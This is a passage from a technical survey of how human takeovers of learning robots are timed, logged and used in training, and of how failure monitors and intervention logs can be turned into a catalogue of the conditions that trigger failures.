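The progress rule performs best, but nobody took over at more than four in five of the moments it flagged. A stall makes a takeover more likely but far from certain. The current-action rule also beats guessing, so the current action probably has some influence too.

### Good timing, clumsy steering

Someone who steps in at the right moment may still steer badly. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimate that the actions people took during interventions led to the goal in an average of 3.16 times as many steps as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for complete human demonstrations of the task. In 30.1% of intervention segments, the robot ended up further from finishing than when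 the person took over.

None of this shows what share of takeovers were unnecessary. A person can be right that the arm is stuck and still be clumsy at freeing it. They may also have a different plan from the reference policy, such as grasping from the left instead of the right, and the reference values would then rate a reasonable move as poor. When reading a log, it is therefore safer to infer from a takeover that something was wrong than to infer from the correction what the robot should have done.

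The researchers also tested whether simulated operators could replace real ones when comparing training methods. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, for 48 runs in all, and simulated operators then supervised the same methods and tasks under each of the three rules. Only the progress rule produced the same ranking of the six methods by final success as the real operators. A random ordering would match theirs one time in 720, so the match is decent evidence, but it reflects the combined effect of many takeovers and is only weak evidence about any one of them.

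The timing study had only eight participants, all familiar with teleoperation, and the arm's starting position and the goal stayed fixed within each task. The simulated robot couldn't hurt anyone, so participants had less reason to intervene before something went wrong than an operator whose robot is moving near a person. The paper describes them as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. If their briefing used similar words, it would have encouraged the result.

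### What novices and experienced operators wait for

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied mobile robots and a wider range of people. Their 27 participants, staff and PhD students at two Australian research institutions, watched a tracked robot explore four simulated tunnels. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Each person could help once per tunnel, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The robot's run was a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. Each tunnel had a built-in failure, and the reference time for intervening was ten seconds after the robot got stuck there.

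Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, who came closer to the reference time. The tunnel had a larger effect than expertise, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size) of 0.31 compared with 0.10. The reported p-value for expertise, 0.006, is probably too low, because the analysis treated the 108 trials as independent even though each person contributed four.

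Participants' explanations were consistent with when they took over. Novices mentioned obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or had returned to a tunnel it had already explored. "The robot was stuck near a wall," one wrote. An intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant gave the robot time to explore, then took over because it was navigating inefficiently. The same participant said that in another tunnel the robot might have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

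To test whether the interventions helped, Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each waypoint. The robot explored more ground after help from intermediate and experienced participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. That could be because novices stepped in too early or because they often pointed the robot the wrong way, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Only 19 people rated their confidence, but among them novices were about as confident as experienced participants, averaging 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8, while intermediates averaged 4.2. An engineer who filtered a log of interventions by operator confidence could therefore keep many of the least helpful ones.

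### Do people wait longer with a better robot?

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people corrected a more capable robot sooner. They might be expected to wait longer with such a robot if experienced operators wait because they expect the robot to recover. Sixty people each watched a real robot arm place 64 shapes into holes of matching colours, and could push the arm onto a better path by hand. The experimenters programmed the arm to succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the rest.

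When the arm moved directly to its target, people corrected the better robot after an average of 13.5 seconds and the worse one after 14.3. When they did so, about 14% of the planned path remained with the better robot and under 5% with the worse one. The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The results may also differ from those in the tunnels because a stuck vehicle can free itself, while a shape placed in the wrong hole stays there until someone moves it.

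The experimenters planned every failure, so they could count missed failures and unneeded interventions directly. They report that people missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures and 2.8% of the better robot's. These figures conflict with others in the same paper. The worse robot was set to fail in 48 of its 64 trials, so missing 11.3% of those failures would leave about 5 failures among 21 uncorrected trials, or 26%, but the reported share is 4.1%.

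The numbers fit almost exactly if the labels of the two measures were swapped. In that case, people missed 4.1% of the worse robot's failures and 7.1% of the better robot's, which reverses the conclusion. The reported rates of unneeded corrections, 2.0% for the worse robot and 9.8% for the better one, may have the same problem.

On either reading, *s* was at least 0.88 in both groups, which is high, but participants stood beside a single arm for an hour and watched for mistakes that were in plain view. Even the better robot was due to fail every fourth trial, so the experiment can't show whether an operator's attention fades when failures become rare.

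### Where each model places the onset

Earlier models of takeovers imply different places to look for the onset of a failure. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for training robots from the timing of interventions. Its simulated person intervenes with high probability, such as 95%, whenever their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a set margin. The method penalises the step just before the takeover, which, taken literally, places the fault in the last moment of robot control, although the training algorithm can carry the penalty back to earlier steps. Luo and colleagues accept that the model may not represent real people, and also tested the method with a human operator on a real robot.

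In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, people compare their own action with what they expect the robot to do, so they may take over before anything has gone wrong. The recording might then contain no failure onset, and the engineer would have to ask what the operator feared, such as a glass jar at the edge of the counter. In a test with ten people and a real arm fitting a block through a hole, the model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network did. But it considers only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it misses people who wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before they take control.

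*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models the delay before a person takes over as a tolerance for accumulated error. Each action has a cost, and the person takes over once the total cost within a recent window exceeds a threshold. A serious error can exceed it at once, while small errors have to add up first. A distracted person has a higher threshold and so reacts later.

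People supervising simulated cars for this research sometimes took over late without being told to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues also trained a policy on the assumption that all 30 steps before a takeover were bad. It performed poorly, which suggests that those steps included good actions as well as bad ones.

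| Model | What prompts the takeover | Where to look for the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The current action is much worse than the person's own | The last step before the takeover |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | The person expects a worse action from the robot | Possibly nowhere in the robot's behaviour yet |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Too little progress over recent steps | Where progress levelled off |
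| Zhu and colleagues | Errors have added up past a tolerance | Anywhere in the window before the takeover |

A larger data set from the same shape-placing set-up gives some support to the models that take the robot's earlier motion into account. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, many of them made very late in the arm's movement. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of its path, and the researchers conclude that people judge the whole movement so far. However, both models received the full sequence of the movement, so the comparison shows that people respond to several cues but is weaker evidence that the earlier motion matters.

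Predictions also improved when the researchers removed the distance to the goal, so people may pay more attention to whether the arm is heading the right way than to how far it has to go. The progress formula is based on the number of steps remaining, so it could miss cases where people might intervene because the robot is getting closer to its goal along a path that looks wrong.

Each of the four models probably describes some takeovers. If so, a fixed rule such as "look two seconds before the takeover" would find the onset in only some rows of a log.

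### One operator, several robots

An operator can't react to a robot's stall while watching another robot. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched eight minutes of video of two mobile robots working at once. Fine gripper movements drew a larger share of the glances from one robot to the other than their share of the time, while idling and driving drew a smaller one. One participant reported being bored while a robot was stuck and interested again once it seemed to have found a new object.

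Participants in this study could not intervene, and they had to talk to the robots while watching, which may have affected where they looked. Still, the results suggest that an operator with two screens would notice a frozen robot later than a fumbling one. For example, the kitchen arm's dips over the bottle might draw the operator's eye more than a motionless arm would.

Workload also delays help. *Reverse to Advance* estimates what would happen if one person looked after ten robots, using measurements from a single robot.

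Of the four tasks in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), handling a test tube required the most operator help, at 42 seconds in 1,365 seconds of running. The paper estimates that an operator supervising ten such robots would spend an average of 30.8% of the time helping them, compared with 8.5% for ten robots doing the least demanding task. These averages don't show how often robots would have to wait for help. If the test-tube robots needed help independently of one another, about a quarter of requests would arrive while another robot already needed the operator.

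Robot-gated logs can omit a different part of the delay, the time the robot takes to recognise a failure. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs and had to pause another task whenever a nursing robot assigned them a failure. The researchers timed each failure from when the robot reported it until someone resolved it, so a failure that the robot was slow to recognise would look shorter than it was.

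### Late, or not at all

Measurements show that takeovers tend to come after stalls, but it is less clear that people are slow to notice the stalls. The participant who gave the tunnel robot 10 to 20 seconds had already seen that it was stuck, and so had the supervisors who waited for a simulated car to recover. A log records the decision to act, so it can't be used to tell whether an operator was patient or inattentive. An experiment could distinguish the two by tracking operators' eyes while they are free to intervene.

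People may not notice a mistake when the robot keeps moving. In the third tunnel of the expertise study, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. It hadn't stopped or hit anything, and Jiang and colleagues report that only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. Many participants intervened for other reasons, and on average the robot covered more ground without their help. This is direct evidence that people can miss a failure, but it comes from a single scenario.

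The evidence is weaker for quick failures. Zhu and colleagues saw supervisors take control too late to prevent a crash, but they did not measure how the chance of a rescue depends on the speed of the failure. The claim that people miss more fast failures is an inference from reaction time. The evidence is also weaker for hidden failures, such as an object slipping where the camera can't see it. None of these experiments staged such a slip and counted how often people caught it, so the *s* of 0.20 in the earlier example is still an invented number.

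## Logs from robots that learn from interventions

Most laboratories that log interventions do so to train their robots, not to study failures. Their software keeps the data that helps train the next version of the policy, which is often not the data an engineer would need to work out why the robot failed.

Many policies learn by imitation, copying demonstrations of a person doing the task properly. Small errors can then take the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse. If the kitchen arm grips a bottle a centimetre too high, the bottle leans, and no demonstration includes a leaning bottle. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery from trouble in only 3.68% of episodes.

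### The human-gated loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") in 2011 to deal with this drift. The learner runs, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. The expert doesn't have to take control, so the data need not show when a person would have stepped in. HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, adds that decision. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, set out the human-gated loop step by step:

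1. The policy proposes an action for the current situation.
2. A person who is watching decides whether to allow it.
3. If the person takes over, the robot carries out their action instead, and the software saves it in a store of human data.
4. If the person does nothing, the robot carries out its own action, and the software saves that in a separate store.
5. The policy retrains on the human data, and the loop starts again.

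A laboratory that trains only on the human data can delete the data recorded under robot control without harming the policy. That data includes the robot's behaviour before each takeover, where an engineer would look for the onset of the failure, and all the runs in which no human intervened.

### Sirius and the two seconds before a takeover

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, made use of the robot's own actions too. Their system, Sirius, sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: human demonstrations, interventions, pre-interventions (the 15 robot actions before each takeover) and all other robot actions. It then gives each class a weight in training:

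weight = target share of the training data / actual share

Interventions have a target share of one half, because they show what to do in situations the robot couldn't handle. Pre-interventions have a target of zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and other robot actions make up the rest. With invented starting shares, the weights come out like this:

| Class | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
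|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-interventions | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |

Liu and colleagues give zero weight to the robot's last 15 actions before a takeover. People take over when they think the robot is about to fail, the reasoning goes, so those actions are probably not worth copying. The number is 15 because the operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot performs roughly 15 actions in that time.

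This assumes the onset always falls within the last two seconds of robot control. The kitchen arm hovered over the bottle for 21 seconds before its operator took over. Sirius would ignore the last two seconds and keep the other 19 as ordinary behaviour to imitate. If an operator took over before anything had gone wrong, Sirius would ignore two seconds of good behaviour.

These mistakes do fairly little harm in training, because a weight of zero leaves the steps out but doesn't teach the policy to avoid them. When Liu and colleagues treated pre-interventions like any other robot actions, performance fell in simulation, so the two seconds seem to contain worse actions than average. But that result comes from thousands of steps taken together and doesn't show where the trouble began in any one run.

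Sirius's results come from an earlier generation of small, single-task policies. Liu and colleagues tested it on two simulated assembly tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the policy's success rate beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The share of steps under human control fell over the rounds. At least part of that fall reflects a better robot, because each new policy also succeeded more often when tested without human help, but some of it could reflect a less attentive operator. Only one person operated the robot in each task.

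As the data grew, Liu and colleagues capped the store at 500 runs, though one task alone had produced more than 3,000, and compared five ways of choosing which runs to drop. Dropping the runs with the fewest interventions worked best, and the resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on every run. But an engineer looking for triggering conditions needs the dropped runs, because they show how often the robot encountered a condition and handled it successfully.

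### Rules and quotas

Rules for collecting data can also make one part of a task look harder than another. In RaC, the operator moves the robot back to a familiar position, completes the current step of the task, and then ends the episode. Its policy hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of trials after five hours of training data, whereas an earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours.

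Because each episode ends after an intervention, the robot reaches the later steps less often. One of the RaC tasks, packing a burger into a takeout box, has seven steps. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of an intervention. Of 100 episodes, all reach step one but only about 53 reach step seven. The log will therefore contain about ten interventions for step one and five for step seven, although the two steps are equally difficult. An engineer can correct for this by dividing each step's interventions by the number of episodes that reached it, if the laboratory kept that number. RaC's training set also omits the robot's own actions from every episode with an intervention.

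Raw totals may not reflect the robot's performance, because experimenters often fix them in advance. A round of Sirius ended when the number of intervention steps reached a third of the number of demonstration steps, and Cai and colleagues stopped after 2,000 steps of expert involvement. With a quota like this, a better robot just takes longer to reach the same total.

### Reinforcement learning and larger policies

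Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Failed runs are useful training data too, so these methods have a reason to keep more of the record. HIL-SERL, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, combines demonstrations and live corrections with reinforcement learning on real robots. *ROVE* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to human interventions on humanoid robots, reports that this combination substantially speeds up learning.

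The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used a similar combination to improve a large vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP in *π\*0.6*. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. The software then marks an action as positive if it led to a better result than the value function predicted, and as negative otherwise. The VLA model trains on both kinds of action, with their marks, and in operation it receives an instruction to produce positive ones.

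Amin and colleagues trained the model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, the robot's successful completions per hour more than doubled and its failure rate roughly halved. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except that laundry task.

For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. The numbers were the same in both rounds although the policy had improved, which suggests that the company planned them. The 37.5% share of attempts with interventions therefore doesn't measure how often operators had to intervene.

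RECAP marks every human correction as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but that taking over disrupts the run and even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The clumsy steering in the earlier timing experiment supports this concern. Some newer methods do not treat every correction as good. *ROVE* treats corrections as mixed in quality, and *BEE* (2026) keeps the policy close to the human only in the directions of movement where people's corrections are consistent. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops.

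### When the robot decides to ask

Watching a robot continuously takes a lot of a person's time, so robot-gated methods use software to determine when a person should help. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such software, requests for help must come early enough to avoid failure but be selective enough to limit human effort.

Switching from human-gated to robot-gated interventions changes which moments the log records. A human-gated log contains moments that worried someone who was watching the whole run, whereas a robot-gated log contains moments when a score crossed a threshold. Between those moments, there may be nobody watching, so a failure during which the score stays low may go unseen.

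Engineers have tried many scores for predicting when a robot needs help. Ensemble-DAgger trains several copies of a policy and hands control to a person when their outputs differ. ThriftyDAgger hands over control when the situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on human time. Failure classifiers such as SAFE train on runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, then estimate the chance of failure from the policy's internal signals. These classifiers need examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect.

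AIM, a method by Cai and colleagues, learns to predict when an expert would step in. During one or two fully supervised runs, it compares the robot's actions with the expert's. A network learns to score the expert's actions −1, and the robot's actions +1 where they differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. It also passes scores back to earlier steps so that the robot can request help before a mistake happens. The robot requests help whenever its score is in roughly the top 5% of scores from its recent driving.

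Cai and colleagues compared AIM with other methods in a driving simulator. The expert in every case was a neural network, which completed 84% of test drives on its own.

| Method | Who decides | Training steps | Share controlled by the expert | Success afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 2,000 | 45% | 61% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Robot | 3,600 | 55% | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9,500 | 21% | 58% |
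| AIM | Robot | 7,700 | 24% | 82% |

AIM clearly produced the best driver for the same expert effort. The shares of steps the expert controlled are harder to compare, because the researchers counted time spent watching toward the 2,000-step budget in human-gated methods, but only time spent driving in robot-gated ones. HG-DAgger's 45% therefore covers only the beginning of training, when the policy was at its worst. On a simpler maze-like task, the expert controlled 12% of steps with HG-DAgger and 9% with AIM.

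### Drops and plateaus in progress

People tend to take over when progress stalls, and *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a monitor based on the same principle. A general-purpose model estimates from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. One rule detects a sharp fall over the last 75 estimates, as when an object slips from the gripper, and another detects when there is no upward trend over the last 225, as when the robot repeatedly misses a grasp.

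On four simulated tasks, the monitor's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the failed runs that the monitor flags and the successful runs that it leaves alone. If *s* and *f* here refer to whole runs, then

balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − f) / 2, so s − f = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 0.96 therefore means that *s* − *f* is 0.92, so the monitor's *s* must be at least 0.92 and its *f* at most 0.08. The formula for estimating the failure rate from the intervention rate divides by *s* − *f*. Since this difference is close to 1, small errors in *s* and *f* do not distort the estimate much.

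However, the monitor needs more time to reach higher accuracy. On one task, it could reach an accuracy of 0.80 with alarms that came, on average, 18% of the way through the time allowed, but reaching 0.95 pushed that average to 39%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor raises an alarm only once a failure has begun to show, which makes it a poor fit for high-risk settings.

The researchers also tested the progress monitor on four real tasks, using the settings they had chosen in simulation. Two rounds of corrections raised the policy's success rate from 65% to 80% at stacking blocks, from 20% to 40% at putting a marker in a cup, from 35% to 45% at moving a slice of bread, and from 75% to 90% at emptying a basket. ThriftyDAgger and another older method often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well, while the progress monitor rarely did. The number of unneeded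 interventions in a robot-gated log can therefore depend on the score used to trigger requests for help.

### Comparing a run with demonstrations

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a system for supervising several robots at once, uses a detector called FLOAT. FLOAT uses the policy's own image encoder to turn each moment of a run into a list of numbers. Moments that look alike to the policy get similar lists. FLOAT then compares the run so far with each of 50 demonstrations using optimal transport, a mathematical method that measures the difference between two distributions by finding the most efficient way to turn one into the other.

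In a toy example, a demonstration has two moments, "gripper at the bottle" and "gripper at the tray", each with half the weight. The mismatch is 0 between identical moments and 0.8 between "bottle" and "tray". A finished run with one moment of each kind has a total mismatch of 0. If the robot spent both moments at the bottle, half the weight has to move between unlike moments, and the total is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. FLOAT takes the total for the closest demonstration and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold, which the software sets from the totals of earlier successful runs. A queue then assigns the robot to a free operator.

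Yu and colleagues tested FLOAT on four real tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each task had three rounds of 30 attempts. FLOAT's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95%, more than 20% better than earlier detectors. ARMADA needed more human help than Sirius in the first round, but its intervention rate fell by 23.3% over the rounds, more than twice the reduction with Sirius. Its success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius.

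Even 95% accuracy may not be enough for a robot that rarely fails, because false alarms can outnumber real ones. If a detector flags 95% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones, and 2% of runs fail, only about 28% of its alarms are correct.

### Confident errors

Suppose someone leaves the cap off a bottle of tea. The kitchen arm picks it up and swings it across the counter as it would a closed bottle, spilling tea on the way. Several copies of the policy would predict similar movements because they were all trained on closed bottles. The transport cost stays low because the images look much like the demonstrations, and estimated progress rises as the bottle nears the tray. The missing cap may have little effect on any of these scores until the tea is on the floor, and perhaps not even then.

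Each kind of score measures something that often accompanies failure, such as disagreement, unfamiliarity or lack of progress, but a confident error may involve none of these. In a small example from Cai and colleagues, set in the driving simulator, the expert stepped in when a car ahead suddenly turned right, but the disagreement score stayed below its threshold. On a later bend, the same score triggered a request for help although the policy was driving well. Disagreement tends to be low in familiar situations, even if the policy's action is wrong.

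*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a monitor for inconsistent actions with one for lack of progress, and reports earlier and more reliable intervention than with either alone. But combining monitors helps only if at least one of them detects the failure. When Yu and colleagues added an action-consistency score to FLOAT, performance stayed about the same. The progress monitor would also have trouble with runs that succeed unsafely, like those in the stacking benchmark described earlier, because those runs still make progress.

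The same detector can also perform very differently with different policies. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that measures how far a VLA model's internal signals stray from those it produces on its training tasks. On one simulated picking task, its average precision was 96% with one model and 61% with another. Part of that gap may come from a difference in the models' failure rates, which also affect average precision.

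ARMADA counts an attempt as a success if it reaches the time limit without an alarm, which can hide missed failures. Because FLOAT sets its threshold from successful runs, a failure it missed could then become part of its standard for normal behaviour.

### Clues to the onset

Some of these methods produce evidence about when a failure began as a by-product. After an alarm, ARMADA rewinds the robot to the latest moment at which FLOAT's score was no more than a fifth of its current value, and a person restores the scene to match. An engineer could take that moment as a first guess at when the run was still normal. Yu and colleagues judged the rewinding by how well the robot learned afterwards and did not compare it with human-labelled onsets. RECAP's value function offers a similar clue, because in the examples that Amin and colleagues present, its predictions drop when the robot makes a mistake.

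Zhao and colleagues judge the timing of a takeover by what happens just after it. If the expert's first movement undoes what the robot just did, the takeover probably came late. During the takeover, the policy keeps generating actions, which the robot does not execute. If these closely match the expert's actions, and the expert undid nothing, the takeover probably came too early. Any laboratory that saves the policy's unexecuted actions could use this check to look for unneeded interventions. However, Zhao and colleagues developed it mainly in simulation, with an automated expert instead of a person.

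The robot's visible movement lags behind the policy's decision, which makes the trigger harder to find. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time. RaC's policy plans one second ahead and carries out half of that before planning again, so an operator who reacts to a bad movement may be reacting to a decision made half a second earlier. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) saves the movements the policy had planned but not yet carried out when the person took over. These show what the robot was about to do, but not how the task would have ended.

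### Which situations caused the interventions

Liu and colleagues start from the complaint that users of learned robots can't tell how often the robots fail or in what circumstances. The main results of these studies provide much more information about the frequency of failures than about their circumstances.

| Study | Tasks | Figures on interventions | Closest to a breakdown by situation |
|---|---|---|---|
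| Liu and colleagues (Sirius) | 2 simulated, 2 real | Share of steps under human control | Timelines of ten runs, without causes |
| Hu and colleagues (RaC) | 1 simulated, 3 real | Split between recovering and correcting | Number of sub-tasks completed |
| Amin and colleagues (RECAP) | Laundry, espresso, boxes | Attempts with interventions | Success at four stages of box assembly |
| Cai and colleagues (AIM) | 2 simulators | Share of steps under expert control | Map of requests on one road |
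| Yu and colleagues (ARMADA) | 4 real | Intervention rate by round | Separate rates for each task |
| Li and colleagues (Reward-DAgger) | 4 simulated, 4 real | Score combining success and interventions | Separate scores for each task |
| Zhao and colleagues (TimelyDAgger) | 11 simulated variants, 1 real | Quality of the expert data | Results for each staged change |

Some of these breakdowns classify the person's response without identifying what prompted it. Hu and colleagues sorted human steps into recovery, which moves the robot back to a familiar state, and correction, which pushes the task forward. Without RaC's rule, people spent between three and ten times as many steps correcting as recovering. The same recovery could follow a slipped grip, a bent box or a badly placed spatula.

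Other breakdowns show where in a task the robot failed. In box assembly, the final RECAP policy folded and labelled the box in about 90% of attempts but had more trouble placing it on the stack at the end. Most failures happened because the robot ran out of time. The breakdown doesn't identify the conditions that led to these failures. Amin and colleagues mention that flattened boxes stick together and bend, but they don't count how often this led to an intervention.

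The map of requests from AIM shows the conditions under which the robot asked for help. On a straight simulated road with traffic cones and a roadblock, the robot asked only near the obstacles, while a robot using ThriftyDAgger also asked on empty stretches. The map is a single example, and Cai and colleagues had placed the obstacles on the road.

Zhao and colleagues provide the fullest breakdown, again of conditions they created themselves. They trained policies on a narrow set of scenes and then changed an object's position, its orientation or the object itself. In a drawer task with one VLA model, after training on the expert's corrections, the policy succeeded in 68% of trials when they moved the handle, 66% when they turned the object the robot had to grasp, and 64% when they moved the place where it had to put the object. In a real-world test, they trained a robot to plug in a cable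 with the target board in one position and then moved the board. The robot had trouble mainly with the final insertion, not with picking up the cable or passing it between its grippers.

The clearest link between a specific circumstance and a specific failure comes from an experiment without interventions. Amin and colleagues found a T-shirt layout that often made their earlier policy fold the shirt incorrectly, judged by a strict rule that the collar had to face up. They started every attempt from that layout, and after two rounds of reinforcement learning with 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The layout is close to a confirmed triggering condition, but it doesn't fully qualify because a badly folded shirt isn't a hazard.

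### From the laboratory to deployment

Intervention rates from these studies probably don't apply to deployed robots. The experimenters chose the scenes, so how often a condition appears in the log reflects the experiment's design. To compare methods fairly, Yu and colleagues matched the robot's starting pose and the arrangement of objects across methods, trial by trial. A customer's kitchen would have objects and lighting that nobody had planned for.

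The supervisors also differ. Operators who know the policy and watch a single robot are likely to catch more failures than someone responsible for several, so *s* is probably higher in the laboratory. Their *f* could be lower, because they recognise harmless hesitations and leave the robot alone, or higher, because they step in early to get more training data. Hu and colleagues, for instance, told their operators to intervene as soon as the robot began to leave its expected course.

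Rare conditions are also easy to miss in a small number of trials. Li and colleagues tested each version of their real-robot policy 20 times. By the earlier calculation, a type of failure that never appears in 20 trials could still occur in up to about 14% of attempts. Pooling the rounds would enlarge the sample but mix different versions of the policy.

Laboratories have the advantage that they can let a robot fail. Li and colleagues recorded 200 runs of each simulated task without help and compared the monitor's alarms with what happened. This gives *p*, *s* and *f* separately, whereas a company's log of interventions gives only their combined effect. The same approach would work for a suspected cause of failure in a customer's kitchen. Someone could run the arm 200 times on clear bottles filled with cold water, half the time under the lamp and half without it, and count how many tip over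 in each condition.

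## Turning a log into a catalogue of conditions

The training studies rarely noted what triggered an intervention, so an engineer usually has to reconstruct the trigger from the recordings. This takes seven steps, and each can introduce its own error.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut out a window | Recording and intervention times | A clip of each intervention and the time before it | The clip starts after the trouble did |
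| 2. Merge repeated takeovers | Clips in time order | One event per encounter | Two separate failures become one event |
| 3. Find the onset | One event | The time at which the behaviour began to go wrong | The chosen time marks the operator's reaction or a harmless oddity |
| 4. Describe the scene | Images and sensor data around the onset | A short account of the surroundings and the robot's behaviour | The account is plausible but wrong |
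| 5. Group similar events | All the descriptions | Groups of events | Events that look alike but have different causes end up together |
| 6. Propose a condition | A group, plus the runs without interventions | A candidate condition | The circumstance only accompanies the real one |
| 7. Test it | The candidate and a matched control | A confirmed, narrowed or rejected condition | The test changes something else as well |

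In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) automated steps 1, 4 and 5 for recordings of known failures. Their software does not test the categories it finds, so its output is a list of candidates.

### Windows and repeated takeovers

Ten seconds is probably too short a window for many failures. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework. In one version of the system, an AI monitor at first checked the previous 10 seconds of video for signs that the policy was stuck. Problems such as repeated failed grasps took longer than that to develop, so the team increased the window to 30 seconds.

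A longer clip contains more near-identical images, which makes it harder for a person or a model to review. Gupta and colleagues' software starts at the failure and works backwards and forwards in time, keeping an image only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. When a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) was given these images, its explanations agreed with experts' for 76% of simulated failures, compared with 66% to 69% when the images were taken at fixed intervals.

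A simple rule would merge takeovers that involve the same object in the same task and are less than a minute apart. This would reduce robot A's 40 takeovers in the earlier example to 10 events. A rule based on time alone would also merge a takeover for a fumbled bottle with one for an unrelated cup that the arm knocked over 30 seconds later.

### Three ways to find the onset

The kitchen arm had been hovering since 14:02:10 when its operator took over at 14:02:31. If the clear bottle under the lamp first came into view at 14:01:58, three common methods could give three different times.

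| Method | Time it might give | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed look-back of two seconds | 14:02:29 | The operator was about to react |
| Loss of progress | 14:02:10 | The arm began to hover |
| Anomaly score | 14:01:58 | The unfamiliar scene came into view |

A fixed look-back, like the one in Sirius, needs only the takeover time, but here it misses almost all of the hovering. Loss of progress works well for marking the onset of stalls. An engineer with the whole recording can trace the progress estimate back from the takeover to the last moment it was rising. This can place the onset too late if the robot was making good progress on the wrong object.

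*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with such early mistakes by attributing each failed run to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. The study used a simulated robot that drives between workspaces in a kitchen. If the robot misses a grasp and never picks up the object, for example, the failure counts as a grasping error, even though the robot later tries to place the object empty-handed. Software proposed the labels and people checked them. Three reviewers all agreed on the broad category for 26 of 30 sampled failures.

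The rule is harder to apply to takeovers. An engineer can identify the earliest error still uncorrected at the takeover, but can't tell whether the robot would have recovered from it if the operator had waited.

Anomaly scores measure how far a scene or an action departs from normal examples, but an unfamiliar scene need not lead to failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* tested a box-closing policy on boxes of sizes and shapes outside its training data. A score based on the policy's own image features flagged every failed run, after an average of 1.6 seconds, but it also flagged every successful run because it was detecting the unfamiliar boxes. A score based on the consistency of the policy's planned actions took an average of 14.7 seconds to detect a failure, but it caught 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes.

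Both scores could be useful for a catalogue. The image score may show when the robot encountered the condition, and the action score may show when its behaviour began to get worse.

### Separating failures from harmless deviations

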